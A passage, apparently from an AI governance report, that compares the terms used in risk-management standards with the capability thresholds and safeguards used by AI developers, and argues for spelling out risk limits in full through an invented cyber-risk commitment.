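| Term in risk standards | Closest practice among AI developers | What the translation can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk criteria | Capability thresholds | The thresholds rarely state a likelihood or severity of harm |
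| Risk analysis | Mainly tests of the model | A test score is not an estimate of risk |
| Risk evaluation | Comparing the model's capabilities with the thresholds | Developers usually use "evaluation" for the test itself |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, or "mitigations" | In ISO's usage, treatment can include accepting a risk or transferring it to someone else |

Such a table helps readers find the relevant part of a document. It becomes dangerous if they treat the paired terms as synonyms, because replacing "risk criterion" with "capability threshold" leaves out the likelihood and severity of the harm.

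### Replacing the label with a full statement

A developer could instead write out who bears the risk, how it is measured, over what period, what the limit is, and what happens if the risk exceeds it. Compare "Cyber risk is within our tolerance" with this invented commitment:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Bearer | People and organisations outside the company |
| Measure | The increase in the chance of a cyberattack that causes them over $1 billion in damage, from all the company's models together, with safeguards on, compared with a world without language models |
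| Period | One year |
| Limit | 0.1 percentage points |
| Consequence | The company suspends access to the models' hacking abilities within a week |

This answers all five questions from the start of the section. The bearer shows whose risk it is, and the consequence makes the limit binding. The measure needs the most detail because it has to specify the safeguards, the models and the baseline. A company could fill in every row and still mislead a regulator if it described the measure only as "cyber risk".

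A regulator could also compare such statements across companies. If ten developers each had a limit of 0.1 percentage points and the effects of their models added up, the total increase could reach one percentage point. The regulator might decide this was too much and ask every developer for a lower limit. It could not do this calculation if the developers had said only that cyber risk was "acceptable".

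The main disadvantage is false precision. A figure of 0.1 percentage points looks scientific even if it rests on little more than a guess, and *Open Problems* warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty. The developer should therefore publish a range and the reasons for it. If the estimate runs from 0.02 to 2 percentage points, it also needs a rule for what to do when only part of the range is below the limit.

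A developer that cannot estimate the probability at all can still state the other details. It could promise not to release a model that can break into a well-defended network unless the model's safeguards stop 99% of attempted attacks in testing, and to withdraw the model if the safeguards later fail that test. A regulator can check whether the developer has kept this promise, although the promise does not show how much risk the public will bear.
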